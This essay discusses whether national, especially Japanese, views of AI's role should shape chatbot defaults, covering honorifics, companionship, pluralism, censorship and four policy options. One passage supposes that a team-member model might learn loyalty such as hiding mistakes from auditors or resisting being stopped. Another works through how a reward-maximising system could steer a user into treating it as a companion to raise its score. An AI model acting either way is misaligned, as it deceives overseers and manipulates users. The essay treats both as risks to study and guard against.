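Japanese grammar leaves the agent less choice when it talks to customers. In polite business Japanese, people speak humbly about their own company and respectfully about the customer's, so an employee talking to a customer drops the honorific from their own president's name. The agent has to speak as an insider too, even if everybody regards it as software. If it kept the honorific, it would make a mistake that companies train new recruits to avoid.

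There is very little evidence that Japanese workers want AI treated as a member of the team, and the best figures suggest they don't. In the communications ministry's survey of four countries, only 4.0% of Japanese respondents said AI was a colleague, the lowest share. When Dentsu asked 350 people to describe AI in their own words, the most common answer was "a convenient tool", though some wrote "partner" or "sidekick". The idea of AI as a member of society comes mostly from academics, as in Article 9 of JSAI's guidelines.

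Membership could fit quite well with accepting shutdown. Large Japanese companies regularly transfer employees between departments, and a good employee hands over the work properly before leaving. A model that learned this part of the role would be easy to replace.

But members of a group also expect loyalty from one another. Colleagues defend each other's jobs and sometimes hide each other's mistakes from auditors. Models learn from text that shows people doing this, so a model that developers train to see itself as part of the team could learn the loyalty as well as the good manners. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by giving the same model the role of either a tool or a team member, then telling it to stop halfway through a task.

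People's reactions also matter, since some users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* felt responsible for their companion's emotional well-being. If Mori's team felt this way about their agent, they might delay an update that fixed a serious fault or be slow to report the agent's errors. An agent that spoke like a tool would avoid much of this but might be less pleasant to work with. A sensible local default would let the agent say "we" and thank people but forbid it to bargain over being corrected or switched off.

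### Style, default or safety

A difference is a matter of style if the user learns the same facts and can do the same things either way. It is a matter of defaults if the user gets something different but can change it. It is a matter of safety if the wrong behaviour could seriously harm someone or weaken people's control over the system.

| Behaviour | Mainly a matter of | What could vary in Japan | What should stay the same everywhere | Evidence of a national difference |
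| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candour | Style | How softly the model refuses | No false statements, and plain words in emergencies | Thin |
| Disagreement | Default | How readily and how privately it raises objections | It mentions errors that could hurt other people | Thin |
| Companionship | Default, but safety for vulnerable users | Greetings, persona and talk of friendship | No invented needs, and no turning users against other people | Moderate for what people call AI, thin for dependence |
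| Self-presentation | Style in conversation, safety at shutdown | "We", humble forms and thanks | It accepts correction and shutdown | Very thin, and it favours the tool |

Companionship is the hardest to classify because the same words can belong to different categories at different times. Greeting a user with *okaeri* ("welcome home") on the first night is a matter of taste. If the man in Osaka has stopped answering his sister's calls by the three-hundredth night, the greeting may be part of a problem, but a model with no memory of earlier conversations would greet him the same way. A developer that offered a warm Japanese persona would therefore need a way to notice the change, which means storing some of his most private messages.

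## Should national views of AI's role shape training? The argument by premises

A developer could protect a lonely user's messages perfectly and still have no good reason to give Japanese users a different chatbot from everyone else's. Someone who thinks it should could argue from five premises:

1. **Difference:** Nations hold different views of AI's proper role.
2. **Reasonableness:** Some of these differences are reasonable.
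3. **No neutrality:** Every default favours some view.
4. **The nation as a unit:** Nations are fitting groups to set defaults for.
5. **Safety:** Developers can adjust defaults without making models less safe.

If all five premises are true, AI companies should let national views shape the defaults they train into their models. "Shape" here means that a company gives a country's views some weight but can still overrule them, for example when an individual user has asked for something else.

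### Do nations hold different views?

One could object that views belong to individuals rather than nations. In the communications ministry's survey of four countries, large majorities in both Japan and the United States did not call generative AI a friend. The ministry also asked people what AI is to them rather than what it should be. A widower, for example, might call his chatbot a friend but wish that nobody had designed it to act like one.

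A defender can reply that the premise requires only that the mix of views differ between countries. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, suggest how such a difference could arise. They describe four functions that relationships can serve. Care means helping someone in need without expecting a return, transaction means fair exchange, hierarchy means that one person may direct another, and mating covers sex and romance. They think every society needs rules for all four, but that the rules vary a great deal between societies. Neighbours in a farming village, for example, may owe each other much more care than neighbours in a city apartment block. Two countries could likewise agree that friends should care for each other but disagree about whether a chatbot may act as a friend.

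For AI, this is more a prediction than a finding. Earp and colleagues rely on measurements from an American sample. When they mention Japan, they cite funerals for robots as a stark contrast with the West, but American soldiers have reportedly held such funerals too. The premise is probably true in its weak form, although the ministry found that people in Japan were less likely than Americans to call AI a friend.

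### Which differences are reasonable?

Some people in AI safety have hoped that disagreements about values would disappear if everyone thought hard enough. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. If everyone would eventually agree about chatbots and friendship, a developer should look for the view they would reach instead of deferring to what each country thinks now.

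In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption behind this, which they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They point out that many disagreements have persisted despite education, information and time to think. They would rather ask how people who disagree can live together.

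Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more modest starting point. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else with evidence and reason alone. Building that theory into powerful AI would therefore impose it on people who disagree. Gabriel looks instead for principles that people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about how to live. This argument supports the premise better because it also works for readers who believe in moral truth.

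Neither argument makes every difference between national views reasonable. Suppose most people in one country believe that nightly conversations with a chatbot cure loneliness, and most people in another believe they make it worse. A good trial could show that one country is wrong, and developers should then follow the result. But no trial could settle whether the man in Osaka should prefer a pleasant evening with his chatbot to a dull dinner with his sister.

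Popularity is a poor test of reasonableness. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They allow for extra restrictions, such as safety, but without them the definition would have counted answers defending slavery as reasonable in many places.

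A stricter test, closer to Gabriel's concern with fairness, is whether people who disagree could accept the result. A woman who wants a plain tool can accept a chatbot that is friendly until she tells it to stop. But it would be unfair to impose on her a chatbot that reported her conversations to her husband, no matter how many people in her country approved.

### Can a default be neutral?

A developer might hope to avoid the question by having the model take no side. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can be "pluralistic", meaning able to represent different values and perspectives. Suppose the man in Osaka asks, "Is it strange that I think of you as a friend?"

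| Kind of pluralism | Definition | What the model would do | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | The model gives the whole range of reasonable answers | Explain why some people would find it strange and others wouldn't | Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | The model faithfully reflects a perspective that someone has chosen | Answer as a friend or as a tool, depending on the setting | A broad setting such as "Japanese" can produce a stereotype |
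| Distributional | The model gives each answer as often as a given population would | Say "yes" on seven nights out of ten, if 70% of the population would | The man gets different answers on different nights |

The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training even a single small model to give answers that cover this range directly. But a summary of public opinion is an odd reply to a lonely man late at night. Training a model to reply this way treats it as a reference librarian, which is itself one view of AI's role.

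The other two kinds have the same problem. A steerable model still needs a setting for people who never choose one, and somebody has to pick the population that a distributional model matches. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for tasks such as simulating opinion polls, and advise against it where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

It is even harder to be neutral about manner, because when the man types *tadaima*, the reply either contains *okaeri* or it doesn't. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) write in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that whether an AI presents itself as a robot or a friend is a deliberate design choice. They also compare raters, who judge a model's answers, to jurors, because a company can tell raters to apply its rules rather than their own preferences. A company that does this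 can't claim that its default is simply what people wanted.

However, defaults don't necessarily favour the country where the developer is based. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to survey questions, before and after post-training, with the answers of people in Japan and the United States. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and rises as they overlap less. For Google's Gemma model, post-training increased the distance from Japan from 0.33 to 0.51 and the distance from the United States from 0.36 to 0.52. For comparison, the distance between the two countries was only 0.26.

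Those models are long out of date, and the distances can be misleading because post-training tends to make a model pick the same answer nearly every time, while people's answers vary across a population. A model that always gave Japan's most popular answer could therefore still score as distant from Japan. But the result is evidence against assuming that any default that isn't Japanese must be American.

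This premise is the hardest to deny. By itself, though, it shows only that companies have to choose a default, and they could choose the same one for everybody.

### Is the nation the right unit?

Japan is an unusually easy case for national defaults because most people who write to a chatbot in Japanese live in Japan or grew up there, and so probably know Japanese etiquette. People use English and Spanish in dozens of countries, so there is no basis for a similar guess about someone writing in either language.

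Even in Japan, the guess fails for many people. A default based on location gives a Brazilian factory worker in Hamamatsu, who writes in Portuguese, manners he may find stiff. If the default depends on language instead, a Korean resident of Osaka whose family has spoken Japanese for three generations gets whatever the majority prefers. A survey of 1,200 people would include too few Korean residents to show whether they want something different. Ainu and Okinawan users would have the same problem.

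Generations may be a bigger difficulty. Earp and colleagues expect norms for AI to vary by age within a society, partly because children are more inclined than adults to treat robots as social partners. Here is an example with invented figures. Two countries each have 100 users, of whom 40 are under 35:

| | Under-35s who want a warm chatbot | Older users who want one | All users who want one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
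| Country A | 28 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 46 of 100 |
| Country B | 32 of 40 | 22 of 60 | 54 of 100 |

A single default for both countries would suit half of the 200 users, whichever default the company chose. With national defaults, country A would get a plain chatbot and country B a warm one, which would suit 54%. If the company ignored nationality and gave everyone under 35 a warm chatbot and everyone else a plain one, that would suit 70%. The real figures could be quite different, but a company that wants to satisfy more people should check whether nationality predicts their wishes better than age does. Defaults based on age would still stereotype the 30% of users they don't suit.

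Someone also has to speak for the nation. There are three obvious candidates, and they would probably give the man in Osaka different chatbots.

The government has the best claim to authority because voters can remove it. Its plans suggest that it would want a chatbot that leaves its user better able to run his own life. But no Japanese party has won an election on the issue of chatbots and friendship, and the government's own advisers disagree about it. Gabriel also denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to determine how AI is used there.

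A representative survey would have the advantage of including people who don't use AI. The man's sister has an interest in how his chatbot behaves even if she never talks to one. But in the communications ministry's survey, even "machine or tool" fell well short of half, so there was no majority view for a company to adopt.

Users know best what living with a chatbot is like. But if a company infers their views from how long they talk, it will give the most weight to the most attached users and none to people who left because the chatbot was too familiar.

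Voting might not produce a national view either. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the roles a chatbot could play:

- The first prefers a tool to a counsellor, and a counsellor to a friend.
- The second prefers a counsellor to a friend, and a friend to a tool.
- The third prefers a friend to a tool, and a tool to a counsellor.

Two-thirds of voters then prefer a tool to a counsellor, two-thirds prefer a counsellor to a friend, and two-thirds prefer a friend to a tool. Whichever role the company picks, a majority would rather have a different one. Gabriel cites the Marquis de Condorcet, who discovered this kind of result in the eighteenth century, and Kenneth Arrow, who proved a more general one in the twentieth. Gabriel still thinks voting is worthwhile, because endorsing a principle gives people a reason to accept it.

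A chatbot's social role may matter more than the country when developers decide how to train it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that developers should often align an AI with standards for its task and role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, instead of an individual's preferences. Preferences change, don't settle many cases and are sometimes unacceptable, and these objections also apply to a nation's preferences.

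In an example from Earp and colleagues, a user says they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, says it has to change the topic, and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This response would be a serious failure from a mental-health app but might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. Japanese and American users would probably agree on both judgements.

An AI's role can't entirely replace national views as a guide to how it should behave, because people in different countries can have different ideas of a good assistant. A general-purpose chatbot may also switch from tutor to companion in the same day, which leaves its user unsure what to expect.

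The premise is therefore the weakest of the five. A person's nationality, or more often their language, helps in making a first guess about etiquette, but it helps much less in guessing whether they want a chatbot to be their friend.

### Can developers adjust defaults safely?

Defaults about AI's role can cause trouble in less obvious ways than helping someone make a weapon, even though most adjustments to a model's manner, such as better honorifics, look harmless.

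Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system trained to earn as much reward as possible over a long period. Suppose its reward at each step, R(*s*, *c*), depends on the situation *s* and the context *c*, such as whether the user wants a tool or a companion. Its total reward is the sum of these rewards over all the steps. The developer intends the system to do well in whichever context the user chooses, but the system can also raise its total by changing the context.

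For example, suppose the system averages 6 points a message as a tool and 9 as a companion, because people rate warm replies higher. Over 100 messages with a user who wants a tool, it would earn 600 points. If it persuaded the user to treat it as a companion after ten messages, it would earn 60 points for the first ten and 810 for the rest, or 870 in total. A model that learned to do this would undermine the choice the developer meant to offer.

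Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training systems to compare outcomes only within a fixed sequence of contexts, so that the systems do not prefer one sequence to another. The researchers admit it is unclear how to do this at scale. The problem should be much smaller for a model whose training scores one reply at a time. Developers could also check whether their chatbots nudge users towards a particular role.

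Earp and colleagues raise the more ordinary worry that a relationship with a chatbot nearly always involves a third party, the company that runs it, which may profit when people keep talking. A company could describe a companion chatbot that discourages users from leaving as respect for local culture. Earp and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to state publicly what role a system should fill and to survey users regularly about the role they think it has. This would suit Japan, since a company could publish such a statement under a guideline as easily as under a law.

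Changing a default can also hurt people directly. When the maker of the companion app Replika updated it, the companions stopped returning users' sexual advances. If a company made its Japanese defaults more formal, the man in Osaka might type *tadaima* one evening and get a reply that sounds like a bank's. Even if the new default is better, the company should warn existing users and let them keep the old manner where it is safe.

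With these precautions, the premise seems true for most differences in manner. It is less certain for companions, whose effects take months to appear.

### The same argument for censorship

Someone could adapt the five premises to defend state censorship. They could argue that nations hold different views about political speech, that some of those differences are reasonable, that no chatbot can be neutral about politics, that the state speaks for the nation, and that avoiding a forbidden subject makes a chatbot no more likely to help a terrorist. They would conclude that companies should train their models to follow the state's view.

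China's rules are a good test of the argument because they contain both political controls and an ordinary concern about dependence. The government's interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, required providers to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image. They also required providers to prevent minors from relying on AI too heavily, which is close to what worries Japanese officials. Under a good version of the argument, a company should be able to act on the worry about children without accepting the political controls.

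The simplest reply is that censorship isn't a default. The man in Osaka can tell his chatbot to drop the honorifics, so he loses nothing by having them as the default. A censor can't offer a similar choice, because the people who most wanted the banned information would switch the censorship off. Arguing only for national defaults therefore doesn't commit anyone to supporting censorship.

But a government could make the milder request that models leave a massacre out of a summary of the country's history unless the user asks about it by name. That would technically be a default, but it would still work as censorship, since people who have never heard of an event can't ask about it. So the argument also needs a rule against hiding facts, like OpenAI's commitment to tell users when a law has made it leave something out.

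Another reply is that the nation may not agree with its government. Gabriel would let a society's principles of justice guide AI only if they had the right kind of support. Leibo and colleagues (2024) note that norms about appropriate behaviour can suppress the discussion that would reveal how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. If people can go to prison for criticising the government, a survey that finds support for its content rules is very weak evidence that they agree with those rules. Surveys about chatbots in Japan have many faults, but respondents don't risk prison for saying that AI is a tool.

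Democracies restrict speech too. Germany bans Holocaust denial, and many Germans may want chatbots to respect the ban. The difference is that Germans can campaign openly to repeal the ban, and a chatbot there can explain the history and set out the arguments for and against it. A company considering whether to train a restriction into its model could therefore ask whether the model would be free to discuss and criticise that restriction. If the model couldn't discuss it, the company should be very reluctant to include it.

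A Chinese official could answer that this test assumes a liberal view of free speech. Leibo and colleagues would partly agree, since they argue in their 2025 paper that supposedly neutral principles always rely on assumptions from a particular moral tradition. They even reject the usual distinction between fact and opinion, on the grounds that communities differ in what they accept as good evidence.

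That makes their framework a poor defence against censorship. If a government's account of a massacre simply follows its community's standard of evidence, a company seems to have little reason to refuse to repeat it. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes", pointing to widely shared condemnations of acts such as war crimes and to rules that protect pluralism. But they regard these as useful conventions that people have built, so a government that doesn't value pluralism can reject them as not useful.

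Gabriel finds a firmer answer in human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Their reasons differ, but Gabriel accepts this because people can agree on a principle without agreeing on why it is right. The agreement is clearer on protection from violence than on the limits of political speech. So a company that refuses to censor is taking a side, and it would do better to admit this than to claim to be neutral.

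Japan has asked for nothing like the Chinese political controls, but a milder case is easier to imagine there. In 2024 Leibo and colleagues considered a law that would make chatbots teach people politeness by rebuking rude users. They found the idea fairly dystopian but thought some other societies might not. A national default could easily cover a chatbot's own politeness, but a chatbot that scolds the man in Osaka for his grammar is trying to change him, and popular support would do little to justify that.

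### Four policies compared

Companies have four main options. Nobody named here defends any of them in exactly this form, but several come close:

| Policy | Who defends something close to it | What its supporters need to believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One worldwide default | Anthropic, whose constitution has no country-by-country defaults but lets Claude adapt | That nations are a poor unit, or that separate defaults are unsafe; they can accept the other premises |
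| National defaults | Japan's Cabinet Office, in part, since it wants AI "based on Japan's culture and customs" | All five premises, including that nations are the best unit |
| Individual steerability | Sorensen and colleagues; OpenAI on matters of style | That the differences are reasonable and adjustment is safe; nations don't matter |
| Local defaults under fixed global limits | Leibo and colleagues; OpenAI in its localisation policy | All five premises, but the nation can be one unit among several, and adjustment has to be safe only within the limits |

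A worldwide default takes the least work to test and is the easiest for outsiders to check. Its main drawback is blandness. As Leibo and colleagues observe, a chatbot often lacks the information to tell whether it is talking to one person in a library or a crowd in a casino, so its developer chooses a manner that will offend nobody in the least forgiving setting. The result sounds like a corporate helpline, which is less tolerable for someone who is grieving than for someone who wants a train time.

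Purely national defaults would avoid some of that blandness but cause trouble when agents from different countries deal with each other. Gabriel warns that decent people often come into conflict because their common-sense ideas of what is right differ, and AI agents could do the same. A Japanese buyer's agent might tell a German seller's agent that it will consider an offer, meaning no, and the German agent might reserve the stock. Each would have behaved well by its own country's standards. Gabriel also doubts that anyone can divide advanced AI neatly into national versions, since the internet has kept much of its basic design despite many governments' efforts to localise it.

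Letting each person steer the model treats minorities best. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural alignment and personalisation as forms of steerable pluralism, so a model that can adopt a country's manner can in principle adopt one person's. A Korean resident of Osaka could then get a model that suits her even if surveys overlooked people like her. But a model needs a default manner, and many people never change it. Personal settings also do little when people share a chatbot. Leibo and colleagues point out that societies find it fairly easy to tolerate an odd individual but much harder to tolerate a group that the majority dislikes.

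Local defaults under fixed limits seem the best of the four, as long as individuals can still override them. Leibo and colleagues imagine a tree of models, in which the company that trains the base model is responsible for the fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and others adapt copies of it to their own users. By "local" they mostly mean app makers and communities, and only sometimes countries. For example, a city could make its counselling chatbot gentle, and a Tokyo comedy club could make its chatbot rude.

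The hard part is choosing the limits. Gabriel suggests borrowing Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. You wouldn't know whether you would be the man in Osaka, his sister, a teenager with a new companion app or a shareholder in the company that makes it. Gabriel thinks people in this position would want AI to be safe and, though he is a little less sure of this, would want humans to be able to control it. They would probably also insist on a truthful answer when they asked whether they were talking to a machine. They would have no reason to set a rule for how warmly AI greets people, because they couldn't know which greeting they would like. So the limits leave room for local defaults where people's tastes differ most.

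American companies would still write most of these limits for Japan's most popular chatbots, and no one outside the companies, including Japanese voters, would have approved them. Leibo and colleagues hope that competition will help, with people moving to the apps and communities whose norms suit them, but concede that moving may be too hard. The man in Osaka would lose his chatbot's memory of years of conversations unless its maker let him transfer it.
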